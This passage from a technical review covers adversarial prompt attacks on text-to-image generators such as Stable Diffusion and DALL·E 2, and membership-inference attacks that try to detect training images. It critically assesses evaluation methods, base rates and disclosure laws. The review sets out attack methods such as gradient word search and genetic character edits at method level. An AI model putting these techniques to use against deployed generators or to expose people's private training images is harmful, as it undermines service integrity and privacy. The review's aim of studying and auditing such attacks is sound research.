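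One picture would not be enough to show that an attack worked, because generators also fail to follow parts of a prompt when nobody is attacking them. *Diff-Aid* (2026) shows cases in which two newer models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, fail to follow the whole prompt. As with similarity scores, it can take hundreds of pictures per prompt to tell a small rise in the failure rate from chance.

The limit on d is harder to set than it is for classifiers. A person won't notice a little noise in a photograph, but a reader can see every change to a text, and a small change in spelling can greatly alter the meaning. If an attacker changes "cat" to "car", a generator that draws a car is working correctly. An attack exposes a flaw only if a person reading the altered prompt would still expect the original picture.

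### Learning word changes from the weights

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, use the weights to find damaging words by gradient. Gradients only work on values that can change gradually, whereas a prompt consists of whole words. Their method, Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), therefore learns a distribution over words:

1. For each position in the prompt, including any new positions at the end, give every word i in the vocabulary an adjustable score ωₖᵢ, where k is the position.
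2. Turn the scores into weights wₖᵢ with the formula below, and feed the model the weighted mix of word embeddings. Keep the noun that names the wanted object.
3. Generate a picture and let a CLIP classifier sort it into one of 1,000 ImageNet classes.
4. Compute a loss and use its gradient to adjust the scores.
5. After 100 rounds, draw 100 prompts from the learned distribution, generate a picture from each, and save the prompts whose pictures CLIP misclassifies.

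The weights in step 2 are

wₖᵢ = exp((ωₖᵢ + gₖᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ωₖⱼ + gₖⱼ)/τ)

where g is random noise that makes the search try different words and τ is a temperature. If three words score 2, 1 and 0 and the noise is zero, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.2 the first word gets 99.3%. A low temperature therefore comes close to picking a single word but still leaves a gradient to follow.

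The main part of the loss is

max( 0, h_y − max over i ≠ y of hᵢ + κ )

where h_y is the classifier's score for the right class y and the second term is its highest score for a wrong one. The loss reaches zero once a wrong class leads by κ. Two further terms penalise text that a language model finds unlikely and text whose meaning has drifted from the original.

Du and colleagues report that ATM had success rates of 91.1% on short prompts ("A photo of" plus a class name) and 81.2% on long descriptions. Random word changes already reached 79.2% on the short prompts, so the gradient added only 12 percentage points there. On the long prompts, random changes reached 41.4%, but they also altered the text less, with a similarity to the original of 0.94 versus 0.84 for ATM. A shorter ATM run of 50 rounds reached 68.7% with a similarity of 0.97, so it succeeded much more often than random changes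 while altering the text less.

The success rate also depends on how it is counted. Du and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the 1,000 classes, but they don't specify how many of the 100 candidate prompts had to work for an attack to count as successful. If one was enough, a prompt that fails 3% of the time would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in 100 pictures.

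Some of the failures do look like flaws in the model. When the attack added "and a feather" to "a photo of a silver salmon", Stable Diffusion drew a feather with the outline of a salmon. Du and colleagues think this happens because the early denoising steps set the outline. They started a picture with the salmon prompt, switched to a feather prompt early in the process, and got nearly the same hybrid. When they switched to "magician" instead, the result looked nothing like a magician.

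Other outputs are less clearly failures. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" replaced the animal with a baseball bat, but many people would read the new prompt that way too. The success rate counts these cases along with the clear failures.

### Attacking only the text encoder

Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, which anyone can download. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, attack this encoder and send the generator nothing until the altered prompt is ready. They add five characters to the prompt, chosen to minimise

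cos( τ(c), τ(c′) )

where τ(c) is now the encoder's output for the prompt c. The cosine falls as the two outputs point in more different directions. If the generator relies on this encoder, a prompt that confuses the encoder should also spoil the picture.

The paper's best search was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging strings, changes them at random and repeats. It ran for 50 generations with 20 candidates each, or about 1,000 encoder evaluations if it scored each candidate once. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the CLIP score, which measures how closely the pictures match the original prompt, from 0.277 to 0.203. Five random characters lowered it only to 0.271. These are averages over 20 prompts with ten pictures each, and no people judged the results.

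In one example, adding five characters to the end of "A black bicycle against a brick wall" produced pictures that looked related to the robot film *WALL-E*. The string began with an E, so Zhuang and colleagues checked whether "wall" followed by "E" explained the change. Adding only "E" or "WALLE" barely changed the CLIP score (0.297 and 0.291, compared with 0.293 for the clean prompt), while the full string lowered it to 0.217, so the film title alone can't explain the attack.

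The same access allows a more selective attack. To remove "a young man" from a picture, Zhuang and colleagues wrote ten sentences, each with and without that phrase, and compared the encodings. They kept the dimensions that changed in the same direction in all ten pairs, then searched for characters that alter those dimensions. The CLIP score for the targeted content fell from 0.229 to 0.186, while the rest of the scene often remained.

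*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gets much larger effects from the same encoder. A genetic search changes three characters anywhere in the prompt, and a tree search then adds three more at the end. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score fell from 0.279 to 0.149 for short prompts and from 0.318 to 0.253 for long ones. The paper calls the attack black-box because it uses no gradients, but an attacker who sees only finished pictures couldn't run it.

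The first stage causes most of the drop in CLIP score. Without the tree search, the score on short prompts still fell to 0.163. In a prompt such as "A photo of a goat", changing three characters may leave little of the word "goat", and the method does nothing to protect it, whereas ATM keeps the noun. The large drop may therefore come partly from the prompt becoming unreadable.

Xia and colleagues show that disturbing Stable Diffusion's text encoder is enough to spoil a picture. They conclude that the model's fragility comes fundamentally from the encoder, which is a stronger claim than their results support. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks on the encoder with attacks that kept the encoding close to the original while pushing the picture away from the prompt. In a test with typing errors,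 picture similarity fell by 0.46 points for each point of text similarity lost when the attack targeted the picture, but by only 0.21 when it targeted the encoder. This suggests that the rest of the generator has weaknesses too.

An encoder attack also has to target the encoder the generator uses. It may transfer to any generator that shares that encoder, but there is less reason to expect it to work if a provider uses a different one or adds a second. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service runs might be able to identify it from its pictures. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on just ten images per model identified the model behind a picture with 61% accuracy. An attacker could train such a classifier on pictures from public models, then look up the encoder of the model it identifies. The paper doesn't test this use,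 and the classifier could only recognise models whose pictures the attacker already had.

### Searching with finished pictures

An attacker without the weights or the encoder can still send altered prompts, score the pictures with an outside image-text model such as CLIP, and keep the prompts that score worst. Gao and colleagues do this with mistakes that ordinary users make. They consider typing errors ("rde ball"), similar-looking characters ("rêd ball") and similar-sounding words ("read ball"). Their search has three steps:

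1. Delete each word in turn, generate pictures from the rest of the prompt, and rank the words by how much the pictures change.
2. Make five random misspellings of the most important word, generate pictures from each, and keep the most damaging one.
3. Move to the next word if the change is still too small, and stop at a set number of steps.

One of their two main measures of the change is a t-test on CLIP scores. It divides the difference between the average scores for the clean and altered prompts by the standard error, so the same difference gives a smaller t-value when scores vary more from picture to picture.

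The attack needed an average of 12 to 21 prompts, depending on the setting. With the typical 15 pictures per prompt, that comes to about 190 to 320 pictures, or $4 to $6 at two cents each. Using typing errors or similar-looking characters took fewer than three character edits on average.

Gao and colleagues also asked three people to rate how well the pictures matched the original prompt. They counted an attack as successful when the rating fell by more than one point, which happened for 70% to 86% of prompts. They left out prompts whose pictures improved by more than a point, which raises the percentages slightly. Some of the drops may be due to chance, since two pictures from the same clean prompt can also differ in quality. Still, this is the best evidence that small edits can cause errors people notice. Such errors don't require an attacker with a strange motive, because a customer's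 typos can cause them too.

Making a model produce a chosen object or style is harder than making it produce just any wrong picture, as *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) points out. In *RIATIG*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from a target picture and look for a prompt that produces something like it but whose wording is far from the picture's normal caption. This restriction on the text is the opposite of the one in the objective above.

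The attack uses a genetic search that starts with 300 variants of a prompt, scores the resulting pictures by their CLIP similarity to the target, and generates 50 new prompts per round from the best 25. A different model, ViLT, judged the results by ranking 100 captions, and it put the target's caption first for nine of ten attacks on DALL·E mini and for all ten on both DALL·E 2 and Imagen. Ten attacks are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about once in every 20 such tests. In a larger test on DALL·E mini, 45 of 50 attacks succeeded.

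The "Imagen" in this test was a third party's public version, not Google's own model. For DALL·E 2, Liu and colleagues ran the search on a surrogate, an open model with a similar design, and then checked whether the finished prompts worked on the real service. This is stronger evidence of transfer than Du and colleagues give, because they show individual pictures from DALL·E 2 and Midjourney but report no success rate.

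Maus and colleagues put four tokens in front of a harmless prompt such as "a picture of a mountain" and try to make the generator draw something else, without using words closely related to the new subject. They use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the prompts scored so far and chooses a next prompt whose predicted score is high or uncertain. Four tokens with 768 numbers each make a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the search stays in a box around the best prompt found. The box grows after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run of failures. The attacker rounds each point to the nearest real tokens before sending it.

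The search succeeded for 25% of ordinary ImageNet classes and 37% of broader ones, such as "wolf". A search method borrowed from attacks on classifiers never succeeded at this task. Each attempt could use up to 10,000 prompts with five pictures each, which would cost up to $1,000 at two cents per picture.

| Attack | Access | Queries per attack | Models tested | How success was judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
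| Du and colleagues | Weights | 200 pictures, half of them with gradients | Stable Diffusion; examples from DALL·E 2 and Midjourney | The CLIP classifier that guided the search |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Text encoder | None to the generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP score |
| Xia and colleagues | Text encoder | None to the generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP score |
| Gao and colleagues | Finished pictures | 12–21 prompts, typically 15 pictures each | Stable Diffusion; examples from DALL·E 2 | A second version of CLIP, and three people |
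| Liu and colleagues | Finished pictures | 300 prompts, then 50 per round, plus tests of which words matter | DALL·E mini, a public version of Imagen, and DALL·E 2 through a surrogate | ViLT |
| Maus and colleagues | Finished pictures | Up to 10,000 prompts, five pictures each | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The image classifier that guided the search |

Even the 2025 attack by Xia and colleagues targets Stable Diffusion 1.4, so these success rates may not hold for current generators. *ContextBias* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on newer ones. It tested FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and two other models for stereotypes, and found that 93.3% of the links between a role in the prompt and what appeared in the picture survived rewording. Ordinary paraphrases therefore seem to change few of these links. But an attacker searches for the rare wording that does the most damage, and an average over harmless paraphrases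 doesn't measure how much damage that wording would do.

### Fooling the scorer instead of the generator

An attacker who searches for prompt edits that lower a classifier's score can mistake the classifier's errors for successes. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of good pictures. An attacker who tries 200 harmless edits, with one picture each, should expect about four apparent successes. Checking the saved pictures with the same classifier won't expose these errors, because it will label the pictures the same way again.

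This is a reason to distrust the figures from Du and colleagues and Maus and colleagues, who used the same network to guide the search and to score the results. A second scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gao and colleagues switched to a closely related version of CLIP, which may make many of the same mistakes as the first, so their human ratings matter more. ViLT is a more independent scorer, but it can only show that a picture fits one caption better than 99 random alternatives, and a picture could pass that test with several details wrong.

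A scorer can also miss real errors. Xia and colleagues re-ran ATM and found that it lowered the CLIP score on short prompts only from 0.279 to 0.269, while the score on long prompts rose from 0.318 to 0.331. These results are hard to reconcile with success rates of 91.1% and 81.2%. The re-run may have been weaker than the original attack, or the CLIP score may barely reflect the errors that the classifier counted, since a feather in the shape of a salmon still looks somewhat like a salmon.

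In the most convincing test, people would compare fresh pictures generated from the final prompts with fresh pictures from the clean prompts, without knowing which is which. They would also describe the picture they expect from the altered text, because otherwise the test couldn't distinguish readable misspellings from unreadable ones.

### When the service rewrites the prompt

All these attacks assume that the generator receives the text the attacker sent. If a service rewrites prompts, the picture comes from p(x | r(c′)), where r is the rewriting step, and the attacker may not know r(c′).

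A rewriter that corrects spelling could turn "rde ball" back into "red ball", and any difference the attacker measured between the two prompts would then be noise. The rewriter might also restore a word that Gao and colleagues delete to test its importance. If the rewriter's output varies, the attacker needs even more pictures to average out the added randomness.

Rewriting hinders attacks on the text encoder most, because the characters the attacker chose may never reach it. An attacker who searches using the generated images can treat the rewriter and generator as one system and look for prompts that still work after rewriting. This is possible in principle, but a rewriter is likely to remove small edits. When Liu and colleagues ran their prompts through Grammarly, a writing checker, it caught 80% of them. A real rewriter might repair fewer, because catching an error is easier than restoring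 the intended word.

A rewriter can also introduce mistakes, such as dropping an object from a long description. Unless the service shows the rewritten text, an outsider can't tell whether the rewriter or the generator lost the object. An outsider also learns from a refusal that the service treated that request differently from one it answered with a picture.

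## What the attacker must know about the training data

An attacker who only wants to spoil a picture doesn't need to know what the generator was trained on. Membership attacks usually require some knowledge of the training data. Researchers often give their attacker a few images known to be in the training data, the original captions or a supply of similar images, all of which are hard to get for a commercial model. Several experiments measure how much each of these helps. The choice of test images can matter even more, and some published attacks may owe most of their success to it.

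### The size of the training set and some of its images

Hayes and colleagues tell their attacker the size of the training set, but the attacker mostly doesn't need it. The attack was most accurate on the images it ranked highest, so an attacker who doesn't know the size can set a minimum score and flag fewer images.

The attack's advantage over guessing shrank as the training set made up more of the candidate pool, and almost disappeared at 90%. Hayes and colleagues suspect that some training images are inherently hard to detect. But part of the effect is arithmetic, because when 90% of the pool are training images, guessing is already right 90% of the time and even a perfect attack gains only ten percentage points.

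Knowing some members and non-members of the training set might help the attacker more. In one set of tests, the attacker had part of the data for a DCGAN trained on a random tenth of either Labeled Faces in the Wild or CIFAR-10. The attacker trained either a simple classifier or a surrogate GAN, labelling the DCGAN's pictures and any known members "real" and any known non-members "fake". The table shows the share of the training set each attacker found. Guessing would find between 10% and 14%.

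| Attacker already has | Trains | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GAN | 40% | 37% |
| 20% of non-members | Classifier | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| 20% of members | GAN | Nearly 60% | No gain |
| 30% of both | Classifier | 50% | 33% |
| 30% of both | GAN | 60% | 58% |

Having only non-members did not help the attacker here, even though they are easier to find than members, since anyone can take a new photograph. Having 30% of both kinds means having about 400 training faces and 3,600 others, which is more than most outsiders could collect.

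Even the 60% may overstate the benefit. Hayes and colleagues describe the goal as recovering the full training set, so the images the attacker started with may count as found. If they do, an attacker who starts with 30% of the faces and finds 40% of the rest, the same share the attack finds without any known images, would reach 58%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 56%. On that reading, the known images barely helped the attacker find new ones.

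On retina scans, the same knowledge raised the result from 22% to 81%, a jump too large to explain this way. But the scans in the training set showed more disease than the others, so an attacker with labelled examples could have found many of them by recognising the disease.

### Captions and similar images

Pang and Wang tested two assumptions together. The attacker either had the candidate's caption or had to generate one, and either half or none of the attacker's auxiliary images came from the fine-tuning set. The first four rows below show results for the four combinations. The last two rows repeat the two tests in which the attacker had no caption, using a captioning model that the attacker hadn't adapted to the style of the training captions. All figures are AUCs on Stable Diffusion v1-5.

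| Caption | Known members | Captioning model | Celebrity faces | Wikipedia | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| No | Yes | Adapted | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Yes | No | Not needed | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| No | No | Adapted | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| No | Yes | Off the shelf | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| No | No | Off the shelf | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Having the original caption or the known members made no noticeable difference on faces and Wikipedia pictures. On MS COCO, the attacker without either did worse, but the size of the drop is uncertain because other tables in the same paper give 0.82 and 0.73 for that attacker. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the four attackers identified between 53% and 60% of the faces, and the one with the most knowledge did worst, but these differences are probably noise because there were so few test images.

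The large drop comes when the attacker can't imitate the style of the training captions. To adapt the captioning model, the attacker needs captioned images like those in the training set, so similar images seem to be more useful here than known members. Even the attackers in the last two rows had similar images, which they used to train a shadow model. Pang and Wang didn't test an attacker who had none.

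This assumption is plausible for an illustrator who suspects a studio of fine-tuning a model on their drawings. The illustrator has plenty of drawings in the same style and only needs to guess how the studio captions pictures. It is much less plausible for someone testing a commercial model trained on images from across the web.

### Why fine-tuned models flatter an attack

All the attackers in that table targeted a model fine-tuned on 100 images for 500 epochs. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, measured how much difference fine-tuning makes. They ran the same attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 as released and on a copy they had fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures. The non-members for the fine-tuned copy were 200 others they had held back. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate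 of 1%.

| What the attacker measures | Access | Original model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at step 100 | Weights | 1.9% | 80.9% |
| Loss after reversed noising | Weights | 2.5% | 97.3% |
| Error in the compressed image after partial denoising | Weights | 2.4% | 99.5% |
| Distance between compressed images, after generating from the caption | Encoders and finished pictures | 0.9% | 7.2% |
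| Pixel distance, after generating from the caption | Finished pictures | 0.35% | 12.0% |

Guessing would identify 1%. On the original model, the best attack with full access to the weights identified two and a half times as many, and the attacker who saw only pictures did worse than guessing. (Dubiński and colleagues call the fourth row "grey-box", but that attacker doesn't see any intermediate predictions.)

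Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found the same problem in the tests behind SecMI, PIA and other attacks. Most of those tests used small models that had been trained on every image at least 300 times. Large pre-trained models are trained on most images only once or twice, which hardly lowers the loss on any one image. The loss also depends on the noise the attacker happens to draw, and Liang and You think this random variation may exceed the difference in loss between members and non-members.

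High success rates on fine-tuned models still matter to anyone whose pictures end up in a small fine-tuning set. The most useful thing an attacker might know for judging whether an attack could work seems to be whether the candidate image would have been in a small fine-tuning set or a huge pre-training set.

### Telling the collections apart

Researchers who do test pre-trained models face a different problem in finding non-members. Stable Diffusion has no obvious ones because its developers trained it on a collection of web images without setting any aside. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023), which introduced SecMI, tested Stable Diffusion with images from LAION. According to Liang and You, that test took its non-members from MS COCO, as did the researchers behind PIA. The test of ReDiffuse on Stable Diffusion also used LAION and MS COCO. An attack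 could do well in any of these tests just by telling the two collections apart.

A direct check is to measure how well an attack does without the generator. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that attacks which never query the model beat the published membership attacks on eight existing test sets. Liang and You applied the idea to image generators by training an ordinary image classifier on 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members, then testing it on an equal number of new images.

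When the members were celebrity portraits from CelebA and the non-members were faces from FFHQ, the blind classifier identified 99.3% of the members and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the non-members. The best real attack, which used the model's gradients, identified 95.2% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. With LAION and MS COCO, the blind classifier identified 90% of the members but wrongly flagged 12% of the non-members.

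Liang and You also report an AUC of 1.0 for the blind classifier on both pairs, but this is weak evidence because they calculated it on the images the classifier had trained on. The results on new images are enough to support the conclusion.

Other attacks may work differently from a successful blind classifier. An attack based on the loss might detect a real trace of training as well as a difference between collections. If a blind classifier succeeds on a test, though, that test can't separate the two effects, so its results are very weak evidence of membership.

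### Building a fairer test

To test Stable Diffusion fairly, researchers need non-members that look like members. Dubiński and colleagues took theirs from another part of LAION-5B, the much larger collection from which the training images came. Its captions were originally in other languages, and a translation program had put them into English. They built the test set, LAION-mi, as follows:

1. Choose 160,000 possible non-members with an aesthetic score above 5, the cut-off used for the training images.
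2. For each one, search for up to 40 of the most similar images in the English part of LAION, and discard the candidate if its closest match is too similar. This removed about three-quarters of them.
3. Train a classifier to tell members' captions from non-members' captions.
4. Keep only members whose captions the classifier mistakes for a non-member's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two groups look alike. They used three rounds.

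They checked step 2 by looking through 300 of the remaining images and found no duplicates. By the "rule of three", seeing no cases in n trials means the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 1%.

Steps 3 to 5 were necessary because a simple classifier could initially tell the two groups of captions apart with 90% accuracy. After these steps, its accuracy was close to chance. The distance between the two groups, measured by an adapted version of FID, fell from 66 to 13.5. Two random samples from the same group have a distance of about 10, so a small difference remained. Das and colleagues include LAION-mi among the test sets on which a blind attack beat the published results, which suggests that the difference still matters.

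Some images labelled as members may not have been in the training data. LAION distributes web addresses rather than images, and about 10% of the links Dubiński and colleagues tried were dead. The image at an address may also have changed since the developers downloaded it. Such mislabelling would make an attack look slightly less effective than it is.

### What survives on matched images

Most attacks do little better than guessing on LAION-mi. The next table, from *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, gives results for Stable Diffusion v1.2. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50 and a true-positive rate of 5%.

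| Attack | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 4.7% |
| SecMI | 0.52 | 5.9% |
| PIA | 0.53 | 7.2% |
| CLiD | 0.49 | 5.3% |
| ReDiffuse | 0.49 | 4.5% |
| DRC, which tests how well the model restores a degraded image | 0.55 | 11.3% |
| Pang and Wang | 0.60 | 12.1% |
| SD-MIA | 0.66 | 16.7% |

The results for versions 1.4 and 1.5 are similar. SD-MIA's AUC stays at about 0.66, Pang and Wang's attack reaches 0.60 or 0.61, and the other six fall between 0.48 and 0.56.

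The two best attacks use only finished pictures, while several others use the model's internal predictions. Access to those predictions doesn't help much if the attack computes the wrong thing from them. It would be safer to wait for an independent comparison, though, because SD-MIA's designers ran this one.

The translated captions also make the result harder to interpret. Both best attacks generate pictures from a caption and compare them with the candidate image. If a translated caption describes that image slightly worse, the generated pictures will look less like it, and the image will seem more like a non-member. SD-MIA worked nearly as well when a captioning model wrote all the missing captions, so translation probably doesn't explain the whole result.

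CopyMark, Liang and You's benchmark, supports the same conclusion for attacks based on the loss. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, with members and non-members both drawn from LAION, SecMI had an AUC of 0.52, PIA 0.54 and a related attack called PFAMI 0.51. All three were also close to 0.50 on a model trained for one epoch on 5.2 million comic images. That test is especially clean because the members and non-members came from a single collection.

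Liang and You trained the classifiers for Pang and colleagues' gradient attacks on 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members. The classifiers separated these images perfectly, but on new images, a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate gave a much higher one.

| Test on new images | Members identified | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5: gradients (GSA1) | 70% | 27% |
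| Stable Diffusion v1.5: blind classifier | 46% | 39% |
| Comic model: gradients (GSA1) | 57% | 42% |
| Comic model: blind classifier | 42% | 31% |

On Stable Diffusion, the gradient attack clearly outperforms the blind classifier. The gradients may contain real evidence of membership, or the attack may have learned to recognise translated captions. A text-to-image model's gradients depend on the caption as well as the image, whereas the blind classifier used only the images. The caption explanation fits the result on the comic model, where the two groups come from the same source and the attack's advantage mostly disappears. Repeating the test with every caption written by the same program would help to show which explanation is right.

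An attacker with thousands of known members would have badly underestimated the false-positive rate. Using a threshold meant to give a 1% rate, the attacker would have falsely accused the developers of training on 27% of the non-members.

### How many accusations would be right

SD-MIA detects 16.7% of members, but it makes too many false accusations to be usable for the investigator with 100 members among 10,000 pictures. It would flag about 17 members and 495 non-members, so only 3.3% of the accusations would be right.

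The general rule uses odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × TPR / FPR

With these rates, being flagged multiplies the odds by about 3.3. What that is worth depends on how likely membership was to begin with.

| Share of candidates that are members | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 27% |
| 1 in 2 | 77% |

An artist whose work has been on popular websites for years might reasonably start near the bottom of this table, while someone worried about a private scan would start near the top. The AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on the ratio of members to non-members. With ten non-members for each member, SD-MIA's AUC on version 1.4 was still 0.66, but at the rates above, only about a quarter of its accusations would be right.

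If one candidate in 100 is a member, an attack needs a true-positive rate about 1,900 times its false-positive rate for 95% of its accusations to be correct. An attack that identified 16.7% of members would therefore need a false-positive rate below 0.009%. By the rule of three, a researcher would have to test about 34,000 matched non-members without a false positive to show that the rate was that low.

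Liang and You say that a rights holder needs to identify only one copyrighted image to prove unauthorised use. Rights holders may therefore test a whole portfolio and report any hits, which raises the chance of a false claim. An illustrator who tests 200 drawings at a false-positive rate of 1% has an 87% chance of at least one hit even if none of them was in the training data, assuming errors on different drawings are independent.

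### The argument that membership inference cannot prove training

Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that anyone who accuses a developer of training on an image must show that the test would be unlikely to flag the image if the model hadn't trained on it. Outsiders cannot find out how likely such a false positive is.

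The direct method is to train the same model many times without the image and count how often the test still flags it. This requires the rest of the training data, which outsiders don't have. It also costs far too much, since Dubiński and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion just once at $600,000.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other images that the model definitely hasn't trained on. But people are usually sure of this because the images are newer than the model, come from a private collection, or differ from the disputed image in some other way. The false-positive rate on those images may therefore not apply to the disputed one, as the 27% in the gradient test shows even for images that researchers had tried to match.

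Matching whole groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because a group's false-positive rate is an average and the disputed image may be unusual within the group. For instance, a test with an average false-positive rate of 1% might still flag nearly every photograph of a famous painting, whether or not the photograph was in the training data.

I find this argument convincing for a single image that has already been published. Membership inference can still be useful for screening, because a developer auditing their own model can check the training data, and an investigator may only want to know where to look next. The argument also doesn't apply to extraction. Zhang and colleagues accept a near-copy as evidence when the image is so detailed that a model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance.

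Liang and You raise a separate legal objection. They say that proof of copying in a copyright case requires substantial similarity between the defendant's work and the original parts of the claimant's, and that a yes-or-no answer about membership doesn't show that similarity. Even a perfect membership test might therefore only support a request to inspect the training data.

### Planting random images

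Zhang and colleagues suggest a way to know the false-positive rate in advance, which is to let chance decide what gets published. For example:

1. Before publishing a picture, the owner makes 1,000 versions of it, each with a different random detail.
2. They choose one version at random, publish it and keep the other 999 secret.
3. When a suspect model comes out, they compute a membership score for all 1,000.
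4. They accuse the developer only if the published version has the highest score.

If the model never trained on the published version, nothing distinguishes that version from the rest, so its chance of ranking first is 1 in 1,000. This gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whatever the model's design and whatever else the model trained on. The owner doesn't need a shadow model or any known members.

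The method can still fail to detect that a model was trained on the picture. A latent diffusion model's encoder may smooth away a faint random pattern, while a detail large enough to survive might spoil the picture or cause a filter to reject it. The model would also have to memorize one version of one picture among perhaps billions of images, and the results on LAION-mi suggest that it usually won't. Publishing the chosen version on many pages would make memorization more likely if the developer doesn't remove duplicates.

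An illustrator could instead use complete drawings, sorting 200 new ones into 100 pairs and tossing a coin to decide which drawing in each pair to publish. If the model didn't train on the published drawings, they should score higher than the unpublished ones in about 50 pairs. The chance of 66 or more is about 0.1%. If the model trained on all the published drawings, an attack as good as SD-MIA on LAION-mi should score them higher in roughly 66 pairs.

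That test is sound with a weak attack, but it requires artists to keep half their work private, and it can't help anyone whose drawings are already online.

### Testing a whole portfolio

The coin-toss test works because weak evidence adds up over many images. If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC for an average over L images is

AUC_L = Φ( √L × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁) )

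where AUC₁ is the result for single images and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows how many images it takes to reach an AUC of 0.95.

| AUC for one image | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1,076 |
| 0.55 | 172 |
| 0.60 | 43 |
| 0.66 | 16 |

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* reports an AUC above 0.95 on Stable Diffusion for sets of 30 images. This is plausible, since the formula predicts about 0.99 for sets of that size. Thirty images is far fewer than the 200 that Kowalczuk and colleagues gave as the minimum for diffusion models.

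*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test for rights holders. It combines several membership signals for each image, then compares the suspect images with images that the rights holder knows were not in the training data. The result is a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the model had trained on neither group.

Averaging scores over many images addresses the objection that individual scores are too weak, but not the objection by Zhang and colleagues. The p-value is valid only if the two groups would have scored alike had the model trained on neither, and averaging makes small differences easier to detect, whatever their cause. Suppose that an illustrator compares published drawings with rejected drafts. The model trained on neither, but it reproduces finished drawings slightly better, which gives an AUC of 0.55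 for single images. With 172 drawings in each set, the AUC rises to 0.95, and the illustrator wrongly becomes nearly certain that the model trained on the published drawings.

A set test is therefore most convincing when the owner chose at random what to publish. If the choice wasn't random, running the same test on a model known not to have trained on the portfolio could reveal a difference between the groups. A model whose training ended before the drawings existed would be suitable. Agreement between several such models would strengthen the case, though each would still differ from the model in dispute.

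### What disclosure rules reveal

New disclosure rules give outsiders some of the knowledge about training data that researchers used to assume attackers had. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can include text-to-image models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks them to name the large public datasets they used and to list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, which for most companies means the top 10%. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

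Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to provide a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information.

Neither law requires a list of individual images, so the summaries don't directly show whether a particular image was used. They are most useful for estimating the probability of membership before the test. If an illustrator's website appears on the list of scraped domains, the illustrator might reasonably raise their estimate of the chance that a given drawing was in the training data from 1% to 50%. At SD-MIA's rates, a flagged drawing would then have a 77% probability of being a member, instead of 3.3%. Most of that increase would come from the disclosure rather than the attack.

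Collection dates help an auditor find non-members, because a picture made after collection ended can't have been in the data. However, a false-positive rate measured on newer pictures may be unreliable. The name of a public dataset is more useful, since anyone who can still get its index can search it for an image. A match shows that the developer could have trained on the image, although they may have filtered it out or found a dead link.

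Details about where training data came from also help attackers. If a developer names the hospital that supplied its scans, an attacker knows which patients' scans to test for in the training data and what similar images to collect.

The EU rules may require the least disclosure about the models that leak the most training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A studio that fine-tunes a public model on a few hundred drawings would use far less than that. California's law covers fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does, but the high-level summary it requires could still leave out the illustrator's name.
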